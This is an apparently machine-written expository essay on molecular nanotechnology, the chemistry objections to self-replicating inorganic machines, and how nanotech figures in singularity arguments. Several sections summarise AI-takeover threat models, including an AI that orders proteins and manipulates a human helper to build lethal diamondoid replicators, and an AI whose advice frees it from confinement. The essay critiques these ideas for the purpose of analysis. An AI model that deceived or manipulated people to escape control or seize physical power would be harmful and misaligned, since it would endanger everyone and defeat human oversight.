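# Nanotechnology in singularity scenarios and the chemical objections to self-replicating inorganic machines

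## What molecular nanotechnology proposes, and the chemistry needed to judge it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines far smaller than a living cell would build products by adding a few atoms at a time at chosen places. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the proposal between 1981 and 1992. He intended the machines to build more machines of the same kind, which is a large part of why the idea matters outside engineering.

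Molecular nanotechnology matters most in arguments for a technological singularity, a hypothesised period in which technology improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. Many of these arguments begin with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, and rely on nanotechnology to carry out the physical changes. Chemists and physicists, most famously the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, have objected that self-replicating inorganic machines would fail for reasons of energy, stability or reaction kinetics.

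The dispute mixes three claims that differ greatly in scope: that a mechanical probe can put an atom in a chosen position, that a factory could work this way, and that a self-copying machine made of rigid material could live off the open environment and outgrow bacteria. A successful experiment on single atoms would not prove that either the factory or the self-copying machine is possible.

### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

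Histories of the subject usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He proposed using ordinary machinery to build smaller machinery in stages. An operator's levers would drive ten sets of mechanical hands at quarter scale, each of these would make ten more at one-sixteenth scale, and so on. The process would end with a billion lathes working in parallel, each 1/4,000 the size of an ordinary one and together containing less than 2 per cent of the material in one full-sized lathe. Feynman expected parts of that size to cling together through van der Waals attraction, the weak pull between any two surfaces in close contact, so that a nut would not drop off its bolt.

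Feynman asked only late in the talk whether people might arrange atoms one by one. He attached a condition: "you can't put them so that they are chemically unstable, for example". Much of the later argument is about how many of the proposed structures that condition excludes. Toumey (2008) observes in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* that knowledgeable people often call the talk the origin of the field, but treats its influence as an open question.

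*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) started instead with the machinery in cells, which is already accurate to the atom. It proposed imitating that machinery and then using the imitations to build something sturdier. The first step was to design proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into definite shapes. Chemists in 1981 could not predict the shape of a natural protein from its sequence, but Drexler argued that a designer did not need to. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, designers would have about 10^600 to choose from.

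Designed proteins would then fit together into machines. Drexler listed parts that nature already supplies for these machines, including collagen for cables, the bacterial flagellar motor for turning shafts, and a single chemical bond as a bearing that can carry about a billionth of a newton. Protein machines would hold reacting molecules in position, as enzymes do, but they would need water and moderate temperatures. To avoid these limits, Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from compact solids with strong covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) in all three dimensions. These machines could run at low pressure or extreme temperatures and handle molecular fragments too reactive to survive in water.

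The paper argues by analogy with past steps in nature and technology, and its author said he was offering no mathematical proof. He also addressed the objection that organisms would already use such machines if they worked. He replied that the same reasoning would rule out the wheel, since evolution produces only what it can reach in small steps.

*Engines of Creation* (1986) took the idea to general readers. Its first chapter, reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), contrasts "bulk technology", which handles atoms in crowds, with "molecular technology", which would handle them individually, and uses "nanotechnology" as a synonym for the latter. The book also described the assembler, a molecular machine that builds structures by guiding reactive molecules into position. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two of the proposal's main developers,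 quotes the description at length. In this design, a box of about a million atoms supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A reader behind it takes instructions from a tape, a polymer whose bumps work like the holes in punched paper, and conveyors bring fuel and building material. With extra arms and a simple computer, the whole machine would have fewer than 150 million atoms, which Drexler rounded up to a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

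Drexler then presented the technical version in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The book begins with the physics of how far thermal vibration displaces a part, how often reactions go wrong, and how much energy moving parts lose as heat. It then covers bearings, gears, mechanical computers and complete factories, and its last two chapters discuss how to build such systems starting from existing technology.

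*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the list of capabilities that Drexler called physically possible and practically realizable. The list includes positioning reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), performing more than a million operations per second in each device, and building production systems that double the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the field under the name "atomically precise manufacturing", said it did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the proposed applications.

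### The parts of the machine

*Nanosystems* contains two designs that later arguments often confuse: a desktop factory and a small assembler that floats in liquid. The assembler is easier to examine. Freitas and Merkle summarise it as having about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, inside an envelope about 100 nanometres on a side.

**Feedstock intake.** The surrounding liquid carries molecules that chemists have made by ordinary means. Each molecule has a part that will later become reactive and a "handle" of several dozen atoms. A receptor in the wall binds one type of handle, rotates, and releases the molecule inside.

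**Molecular tools.** The molecules that enter the machine are fairly unreactive, because they have to survive in solution. The machine converts them into molecular tools, which carry a reactive group and either transfer it to the workpiece or remove atoms from the workpiece. Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chosen bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. The handles of used tools take up more room than the product, so the design includes a pump to expel them.

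The positioning arm is a Stewart platform, a plate on struts of adjustable length, which is common in full-sized robots. It also pulls levers and moves parts between clamps, so the design needs fewer separate mechanisms.

Pressure waves through the liquid supply the device with both power and control. Each piston inside the device moves only above a threshold pressure, so an operator outside selects a mechanism by choosing a pressure. One version has twenty classes of piston, with thresholds 10 atmospheres apart. Drexler acknowledged the drawback that changing from one pressure to another and back also moves every piston with a threshold in between.

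The workspace is sealed and holds only helium, because the tools would react with stray molecules. With impurities below one part in a billion, most devices would contain no foreign molecules, and sacrificial surfaces would capture many of the contaminants that did get in.

This assembler would perform about 200 operations per second and build an object as complex as itself in about a day. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler gave no method for separating a finished copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

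The factory, which proponents now call a nanofactory, divides the work among specialised machines fixed in place, none of which can copy itself. Freitas and Merkle describe ten stages. Receptors sort small organic molecules from a solution, and mills resembling belts and rollers press them together into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Manipulators then join the blocks into larger and larger pieces, which is called convergent assembly. A system weighing about a kilogram would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. It could therefore copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts, a condition called closure.

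The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group around Freitas and Merkle, lists the inputs to a nanofactory in *What is a Nanofactory?* as simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene, small amounts of other elements, electrical power and cooling. The group usually assumes that the bond-making steps happen in an ultra-high vacuum, with an inert gas or fluid as a possible alternative.

A desktop nanofactory depends on its owner for everything it consumes. The floating assembler needs prepared feedstock and a stream of commands. Even the 1986 replicator, which carried its own instructions, operated in a bottle of suitable chemicals. The "grey goo" scenario, in which replicators consume the biosphere, requires a free-living replicator that can find materials and energy in the open environment. Neither of the two designs in *Nanosystems* is a replicator of this kind.

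### Which nanotechnology, and what "inorganic" means

Most products that laboratories and companies sell as nanotechnology today are materials with very small structures. Nanocrystals, for example, are clusters of a few hundred to tens of thousands of atoms, according to the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative. Manufacturers produce these particles in bulk, and the particles do not build anything.

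Cells contain working machines of molecular size, and researchers make artificial ones from protein and DNA. These machines operate in water and rely on random thermal motion to bring their parts together. The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules. The National Academies note that the bacterial version will assemble itself in a test tube under the right conditions.

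*Nanosystems* describes rigid machines that work in vacuum or inert gas, and nobody has built one. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove nanoscale machinery is possible in principle, but he treats Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering as one candidate design among several. Proponents also differ on the route. According to Jones, Drexler favours starting with soft, biology-like systems, while Freitas and Merkle prefer to work on diamond directly.

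The terms for materials also cause confusion. To a chemist, "organic" covers most carbon compounds, whether or not they come from living things. *Description of Diamondoids* traces the term "diamondoid" to the German chemist Hermann Decker, who proposed it for saturated hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms are arranged as in diamond. The smallest, adamantane, has a cage of ten carbon atoms. Zhang (2013), in *Diamondoid Molecules*, calls diamondoids organic molecules.

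Nanotechnology's proponents use the word "diamondoid" far more loosely. The Nanofactory Collaboration applies it to any stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of bonds, including pure diamond, carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide, boron nitride and sapphire. In this dispute, an "inorganic replicator" is a self-copying machine made mainly of rigid non-biological material such as diamond, silica or metal. Diamond counts as inorganic here, although it is pure carbon, because the term distinguishes these machines from the soft, wet machinery of life.

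### Energy released, energy required, and how long things last

Two energies govern a chemical reaction, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what is possible. The energy released is the difference in energy between the starting and final arrangements of atoms. The activation barrier is the energy the atoms must first acquire to get from one arrangement to the other, usually because old bonds have to stretch before new ones form. A reaction that would release a lot of energy may therefore not start, just as a ball in a hollow high on a hillside stays put until something lifts it over the rim.

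Bond energies and thermal energy can both be measured in electronvolts (eV). Heat gives atoms random amounts of energy, typically about kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 0.026 eV. Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, or roughly 140 times kT. Thermal motion therefore almost never breaks an intact carbon–carbon bond directly, though rearrangements that form one bond while breaking another can have much lower energy barriers.

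A simple law gives the rate at which atoms cross a barrier of height E:

k = ν exp(−E/kT)

Here k is the number of crossings per second, and ν is the number of attempts per second, about 10^13, which is roughly the frequency at which atoms vibrate in a solid. The exponential factor is the share of attempts with enough energy to cross. For a barrier of 1 eV at 300 kelvin, E/kT is about 38.7 and the exponential is 1.6 × 10^−17, so k comes to 1.6 × 10^−4 per second. The average wait, 1/k, is about 6,300 seconds, or a little under two hours. Every additional 0.06 eV makes the wait ten times longer.

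| Barrier (eV) | Average wait at 300 K |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 millionths of a second |
| 0.75 | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.0 | just under 2 hours |
| 1.25 | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 50,000 years |
| 2.0 | 13 trillion years |

Temperature affects reaction rates as strongly as barrier height does. A reaction with a 1 eV barrier is at least as fast at 600 kelvin as one with a 0.5 eV barrier is at 300 kelvin.

The energy a reaction releases affects how fast it reverses, because the reverse reaction must overcome the original barrier plus the energy released. A reaction that has a barrier of 1 eV and releases 0.5 eV takes about two hours to happen and about 50,000 years to reverse. If a reaction releases almost no energy, the product reverts about as fast as it forms.

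A structure is stable, strictly speaking, if no lower-energy arrangement is available to it, and metastable if one exists but an energy barrier blocks the change. Diamond is metastable in two ways. At ordinary pressure, graphite is lower in energy by a few hundredths of an electronvolt (eV) per atom, and in air diamond could burn to carbon dioxide, releasing about 4 eV per atom. Diamonds survive at room temperature because the barriers to both changes are high. A proposed machine part that is not in its lowest-energy state may therefore still hold together, depending on the height of the lowest barrier out of its current state.

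That barrier has to protect every site in the machine. If each of the 20 million atoms in Drexler's small assembler were held in place by a barrier of 1.5 eV, any particular atom would stay there for 50,000 years on average. But the first atom to move anywhere in the device would do so within about a day, roughly the time the machine needs to make a copy. With barriers of 2 eV, it would take more than half a million years for the first atom to move.

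Drexler noted in 1981 that an applied force can take the place of thermal agitation in carrying a reaction over its energy barrier. A force of one billionth of a newton acting over a tenth of a nanometre does about 0.6 eV of work. If all of that work went into lowering a 1 eV barrier, the average wait at room temperature would fall from nearly two hours to less than a millionth of a second.

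## What nanotechnology does in arguments for a singularity

Writers on the singularity have used molecular nanotechnology to explain four things: how computers could become faster, how industrial output could double quickly, how the technology's first builder could suddenly gain physical power, and how an accident could destroy the biosphere. Faster computers require only precise fabrication, while the accident requires a replicator that can survive in the wild. A chemical objection may therefore refute one argument without affecting another.

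### Faster computers for an intelligence explosion

The best-known statement of the singularity is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in single computers, in large networks, through close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the human mind. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on several decades of steady hardware progress.

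He took the runaway itself from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. With nanotechnology added, the argument runs:

1. AI systems that can design better AI systems will start an intelligence explosion.
2. The explosion requires far more computing power than today's hardware supplies.
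3. Conventional chip-making will stop improving before it supplies enough.
4. Molecular nanotechnology can supply the rest.

Premise 4 comes from Drexler, not Vinge. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines in which assemblers build much smaller and faster computers, and AI systems in turn speed up engineering. Vinge cites the book for its insight into how far technology might go, but disputes Drexler's view that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. He argues that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that incidentally set it free.

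Without premise 3, nanotechnology would help bring about a singularity but would not be necessary. Vinge considered the possibility that hardware would fall short. He reports that at a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than people generally believe, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap takes about 20 years to close and the larger one about 66. In the pessimistic case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off because chip design is difficult to automate. Assemblers would not solve that problem, because they only build from existing designs.

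Conventional chips have continued to improve without assemblers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, puts the doubling time at about two years for AI chips' computation per dollar and at a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Better algorithms need no new fabrication. Even if premise 3 were true, this argument would require only a way to make very small, precise circuits, and neither the circuits nor the plant that makes them would have to copy itself.

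The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives nanotechnology a larger role. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* summarises his view as three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which together make even biological immortality possible. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil also expects robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain and connect it to outside computers. These robots would be much harder to make than chips because they would have to work inside living tissue. But a factory could make them in bulk, so the plan requires a nanofactory or something like it, not a free-living replicator.

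### Industry that copies itself

An intelligence explosion would not by itself produce more steel, power stations or laboratories. Davidson and Hadshar use "industrial explosion" for a second feedback loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. AI systems will learn to direct physical work, and then robots will do all of it, including making robots and factories.
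2. When machines make every part of the machines, the stock of machines doubles at regular intervals.
3. Accumulated production experience makes machines cheaper, so the intervals shorten.
4. Small machines take less time to build than large ones, so designers will keep shrinking them, eventually to the molecular scale.

Nanotechnology appears only in premise 4, as the last of three stages. The first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which people wear cameras and microphones and follow an AI's instructions. The second is fully autonomous robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold from AI-directed labour, by multiplying factors of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for people who move from office work to manual work.

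They estimate that the robot factories' first doubling would take about a year, and they use two methods to get there. The first starts from American manufacturing, whose physical capital is worth about twice what it produces in a year. Factories that made only factories would therefore double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that. The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, although the expense of building new factories lengthens this considerably. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

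Both methods use present-day physical technology, so the first years of an industrial explosion would not depend on nanotechnology. The later acceleration is more speculative. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled, and they extrapolate this to a billion times as many humanoid robots as exist today. The doubling time falls to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the aggressive one. Nobody could build a humanoid robot in less than a second, so the trend must fail at some point, but the calculation does not show where.

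Davidson and Hadshar therefore use animals to set a limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and the note gives "days or weeks" as an upper bound on speed. An online reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible replicator, and that designed machines might do better. This is a fair objection to calling the figure a limit, but flies and rats consist of proteins, fats and water, as do the bacteria that Davidson and Hadshar offer as evidence that smaller things copy themselves faster. For small machines made of rigid material, they cite *Nanosystems*.

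In their note, AI systems could also develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before the robot factories had multiplied, which could speed up the whole process. They also expect industrial growth to feed back into the intelligence explosion by supplying more energy and computer chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat the technology explosion and the industrial explosion under separate headings, which allows for rapid invention without rapid construction. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought renames the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing" and the one before it "autonomous replicators".

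"Replicator" is a loose word for those factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large set of machines in many factories to make, between them, every part in the set, but they do not expect any single robot to copy itself. This is closure for a whole economy, and it needs mines, power lines, AI direction and, in the last stage, nanofactories. The argument does not require a microscopic machine that feeds itself outdoors. Bacteria replicate quickly but are a poor model for this process because, according to the note, such simple replicators might be unable to go on to build the machines of a modern economy.

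### Sudden power for the first builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses nanotechnology to show how an AI might win a conflict with humanity. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes an AI with internet access that emails DNA sequences to companies, which send back the corresponding proteins. The AI bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a simple nanofactory that builds more capable machinery. That machinery makes "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The bacteria spread on the jet stream, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

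The scenario depends on five premises:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI could design working molecular machines with few failed attempts.
2. It could have the first of them made by ordering proteins and recruiting an unwitting helper.
3. Those protein machines could build rigid replicators that live on sunlight and air.
4. The replicators could spread around the world before anyone noticed and responded.
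5. The AI could then kill everyone and carry on without human industry.

Premise 3 requires the most demanding machine in the dispute. It must collect light, break down air molecules, turn them into molecular tools and copy every part of itself, without the purified feedstock and sealed workspace of Drexler's designs. Premises 1 and 2 are more about how the technology develops than about its chemistry, and they could be true even if premise 3 were false.

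A government or company could also gain sudden power from much less capable nanotechnology. A nanofactory that made missiles or drones in enormous numbers would be enough, and neither the factory nor the weapons would have to survive in the wild. Davidson and Hadshar think ordinary robot factories might suffice, since a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. They add that many of the ways an AI might overthrow humanity depend on controlling new physical infrastructure, which also need not be molecular.

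Nanotechnology appears elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, usually as a measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks that someone will have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His stock example is building nanomachines that destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, and describes it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also argues that developers cannot train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, so the AI would have to apply skills learned on safer problems to a new and dangerous one. Both arguments would work equally well with another technology that is similarly difficult to design.

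### Accidental grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler was concerned about accidents. He warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998. According to The Register (2000), Joy's main worry was destructive self-replication, and he thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. One reason he gave in the essay was that many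 more people could cause accidents or abuses with them than could ever build a nuclear bomb.

The case for an accident can be set out as follows:

1. Manufacturers will use small, self-contained assemblers that copy themselves.
2. Some of these will be able to feed and power themselves in the open environment.
3. Sooner or later one will escape or malfunction.
4. It will multiply faster than organisms can compete with it or people can destroy it.

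Drexler himself later disputed premise 1. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that efficient molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Simple robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would be more practical than swarms of free-floating assemblers. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the announcement of the paper, compares an arm removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials. Its early prototypes could not operate by themselves, so developing it would not involve building anything like a runaway replicator either.

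Freitas and Merkle quote a list from Phoenix's organisation of what grey goo would need in a single tiny package:

- **Mobility**, to travel through the environment.
- **A shell**, thin but able to keep out ultraviolet light and a wide range of chemicals.
- **Control**, meaning a complete set of blueprints and computers to read them.
- **Metabolism**, to break down whatever chemicals it meets into simple feedstock.
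- **Fabrication**, to turn the feedstock into new machines.

A nanofactory has only fabrication and some of the control, so the organisation concluded that molecular manufacturing "poses absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident". That is a strong claim, but the reasoning is sound for the factories it describes, because a fault will not give a machine a metabolism it lacks. The claim would not cover a laboratory that built a self-feeding machine for some other purpose and then lost control of it.

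In their 2004 paper, Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might deliberately build a runaway replicator, since physical law appears to permit it. They called for a ban on building them, but thought a more serious danger was the use of a nanofactory to make powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities. Freitas had gone further in 2000, proposing an immediate international moratorium on self-feeding artificial life made from non-biological hardware. Freitas and Merkle add that free-living replicators may be inefficient and unnecessary, but that someone could still build one.

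Phoenix and Drexler argue that there is little motive to build free-living replicators, because they would take great effort and bring their builder little benefit. A commercial manufacturer has no reason to make products that can process raw materials from their surroundings. But the AI in *AGI Ruin* does have a reason, because it is trying to do without human suppliers. Phoenix and Drexler's argument therefore addresses the fear of an accident but not Yudkowsky's scenario. Only a physical or chemical obstacle to free-living inorganic replicators would count against both.

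### Is nanotechnology an example or a premise?

Yudkowsky presents nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could do. Such an AI would presumably find plans that nobody has thought of, so the best plan people can describe understates its abilities. *AGI Ruin* calls nanotechnology a "concrete example", and refuting one example would not refute the general claim. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comparing the conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against a far stronger program, in which an observer can predict who will lose without predicting the moves.

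Yet *AGI Ruin* also says that detailed analysis has established lower bounds on what is attainable with nanotechnology, and that these "are sufficient to carry the point". A lower bound has to be something known to be achievable. If rigid free-living replicators cannot work, they are not a lower bound, and the claim that an AI could do without human infrastructure needs other support.

Neither design in *Nanosystems*, the most detailed technical treatment, is a free-living replicator like those in the scenario, so premise 3 would remain unproven even if both designs were certain to work.

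In a 2023 debate over the diamondoid scenario, a critic compared the argument to a conversation on a ship. Alice has said ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When Bob, who knows about boilers, explains why they are safe, Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The critic said that she may be right, but that listeners should notice the change of mechanism and become somewhat less confident that the ship will sink.

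A defender answered that the real claim had always been about sabotage. The boilers were one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, so the defender argued that Bob's expertise had no bearing on whether a saboteur was aboard. The critic then imagined a saboteur with ten plausible methods, chosen because they looked like the clearest ways to sink the ship. If all ten were impossible, anyone's confidence in the sabotage claim should fall, so the failure of one should also lower it, by a smaller amount.

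The critic is right about the direction, and simple arithmetic shows how much the size can vary. If there are n independent methods and each works with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent, and ruling one out lowers it only to 96 per cent. With two methods, ruling one out lowers it from 51 per cent to 30 per cent. Someone who believes there are many independent routes to a singularity can therefore rule out nanotechnology and barely change their estimate.

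The methods are probably not independent, however. Suppose a superintelligence has ten methods to try, and projects of this kind are equally likely to be easy or hard for it. Each method has a 50 per cent chance of working if they are easy and a 2 per cent chance if they are hard. The probability that at least one works is then 59 per cent. If one method fails, it becomes more likely that such projects are hard, and the probability that any of the other nine works is 45 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how one failure can lower the chances of the other methods. The size of the effect depends on the reason for the failure. If diamond machines fail because molecular tools stick to each other, that is little evidence about engineered viruses or robots. If they fail because nobody, however intelligent, can design complex machines without years of experiments, every other fast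 route is less likely to work too.

Some defenders read "diamondoid bacteria" loosely to mean anything that combines biology with human engineering, such as a modified cell that makes carbon nanotubes. Others prefer to speak of "covalently bonded" bacteria, although covalent bonds already hold together the proteins and DNA of ordinary bacteria. The looser readings are harder to refute, but *Nanosystems* supports them less because it is about rigid machines.

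In Yudkowsky's scenario, any substitute for nanotechnology has to defeat humanity and leave the AI able to run and repair its own hardware. An engineered pathogen might kill a great many people, but it would not operate power stations or make chips. A robot economy could do both, but on Davidson and Hadshar's figures it would begin by doubling about once a year, in factories that people could see. In some other accounts, AI takes control without any new weapon. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), for example, describes a loss of human control without mentioning biotechnology or nanotechnology. If the chemical objections succeed, an AI takeover would still be possible, but the sudden, invisible version in *AGI Ruin* would lose its only worked-out mechanism.

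## How fast replicators could multiply on the energy and materials available

Yudkowsky's sudden takeover and the grey-goo accident both need replicators that multiply faster than people can respond. If every machine makes one copy of itself in a time τ, and every copy starts work at once, a population that begins at N₀ reaches

N = N₀ × 2^(t/τ)

after a time t. Drexler's 1986 replicator, with its billion atoms and its copying time of 1,000 seconds, has time for 36 rounds of copying in ten hours. Freitas and Merkle quote his comparison. A single machine whose copies stood idle would have made 36 of them, but if the copies also make copies, the total passes 68 billion (2^36 is about 69 billion). In less than a day they would weigh a ton.

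In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley calculated how long a machine that places 10^9 atoms a second would take to make a mole of product, which is 6 × 10^23 atoms, or 12 grams if the product is carbon. One machine would need about 19 million years. After 60 doublings there would be about 10^18 machines, which could do the job in roughly half a millisecond. If each machine also consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second, and the 60 doublings would take a minute. Smalley did not expect any of this to happen, because he objected to the chemistry involved.

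How fast replicators multiply depends heavily on how long each copy takes. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a simple design that needs 10^11 steps and about 28 hours to reproduce. At that rate, 60 generations would take about 69 days.

Freitas and Merkle point out that replicators in such scenarios never stop copying themselves, whereas real ones would break down or go on to other work. If each of Drexler's machines failed after making two copies, about 39 million would be working after ten hours instead of 69 billion. If each failed after one copy, the population would never grow.

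If wear is ignored, the formula for exponential growth soon gives absurd results. A bacterium with a dry mass of 0.3 trillionths of a gram, doubling every 20 minutes, would have descendants weighing more than a thousand Earths after two days. The formula assumes unlimited food, but real bacteria run short of it, so this has not happened in the billions of years they have existed.

### Sunlight and the end of exponential growth

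To make diamond from carbon dioxide, a machine has to put back the energy released when the carbon burned, which is about 33 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, or 4 eV per atom. Better engineering can reduce the energy wasted in the process, but not the 33 MJ itself. Smalley's 10^18 machines would weigh about 23 kilograms if they were carbon, and half of that mass would be built in the final second. Making that half from carbon dioxide would take about 380 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, delivered to a few litres of machinery.

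Outdoors, the main source of power is sunlight. Averaged over day and night, a reasonable figure is 200 watts per square metre. If replicators stored 10 per cent of that in new carbon bonds, the budget for one square metre would be:

- energy stored: 200 W × 0.10 = 20 W
- energy stored in a day: 20 W × 86,400 s = 1.7 MJ
- carbon made in a day: 1.7 MJ ÷ 33 MJ/kg = about 50 grams

While the replicators are sparse, each new one catches light that would otherwise have hit bare ground, so growth can be exponential. Once they cover the ground, a new machine can only shade an old one, and the total rises by about 50 grams per square metre per day however many machines there are. At that rate, a mass of 100 grams per square metre would double in two days, 1 kilogram in about 20 days and 10 kilograms in more than six months.

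Sunlight also limits how fast a machine can copy itself when nothing competes with it for light, because a thicker machine has more material to copy for each unit of area that catches light. A diamond film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. Under the same assumptions, it needs 1.6 hours of average sunlight to make its own weight. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, assumed a higher energy requirement of 100 MJ per kilogram and found copying times of about 3 to 15 hours for solar-powered spheres a thousandth of a millimetre in radius. Spheres a tenth of that radius took about 20 to 90 minutes. A solar replicator would therefore have to be much smaller than a typical bacterium to copy itself as fast as one growing in broth.

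Linear growth could still be disastrous. Freitas estimates that the atmosphere contains 5.2 × 10^14 kilograms of carbon, or about 1 kilogram for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Replicators that covered the whole planet and added 50 grams per square metre per day would use up this carbon in about 20 days.

### Rock as feedstock but not fuel

Machines made of silicon or metal would avoid the need for carbon, and the Earth's crust is 28 per cent silicon and 8 per cent aluminium by weight. Both occur in rock as compounds with oxygen, so a machine that needs the pure element has to pay to remove the oxygen. Standard heats of formation give the minimum cost:

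| Element and source | Energy per kilogram | Energy per atom | Yield at 20 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon from carbon dioxide | 33 MJ | 4.1 eV | 52 g per day |
| Silicon from silica | 32 MJ | 9.4 eV | 53 g per day |
| Aluminium from alumina | 31 MJ | 8.7 eV | 56 g per day |

Switching from diamond to silicon or aluminium saves almost no energy per kilogram. Each silicon or aluminium atom requires more than twice as much energy as a carbon atom, but it is also more than twice as heavy.

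A machine made of silica or sapphire could leave the oxygen in place. The minimum energy needed to build it would be far lower, because the material is already oxidised and would only have to be rearranged. The machine would still need energy to dissolve rock, move parts and form new bonds. The rock could not serve as fuel, because fuels usually release energy by combining with oxygen, and the silicon and aluminium in rock have already done so.

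Some rocks contain iron that can take up more oxygen, and certain bacteria get their energy from this reaction. Freitas estimates that it yields 0.75 MJ per kilogram, compared with about 16 MJ for burning glucose. Even with no losses, a replicator would have to oxidise 44 kilograms of this iron to make one kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide. The Earth's internal heat reaches the surface at 0.05 watts per square metre, about 1/4,000 of the sunlight in the budget above. Natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, while the nanomachine designs that Freitas considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

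A rock-eating replicator would therefore have to stay on the surface and run on sunlight. Freitas called this case "gray lichen". He assumed that the machines covered all the land, collected 400 watts per square metre for eight hours a day at 30 per cent efficiency, and used 100 MJ to make each kilogram of new machine. They would match the mass of all living things in about 2.6 years, after converting roughly the top centimetre of the land.

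### How quickly replicators could consume the biosphere

Living things are a much better target than rock because they supply both carbon and fuel. Turning sugar into carbon and water releases about 6 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so a machine that consumed plants would not need the 33 MJ. Freitas estimated that the living matter on a square metre of land holds about 10^8 joules of usable chemical energy, ten times what a cloudless day's sunlight could provide.

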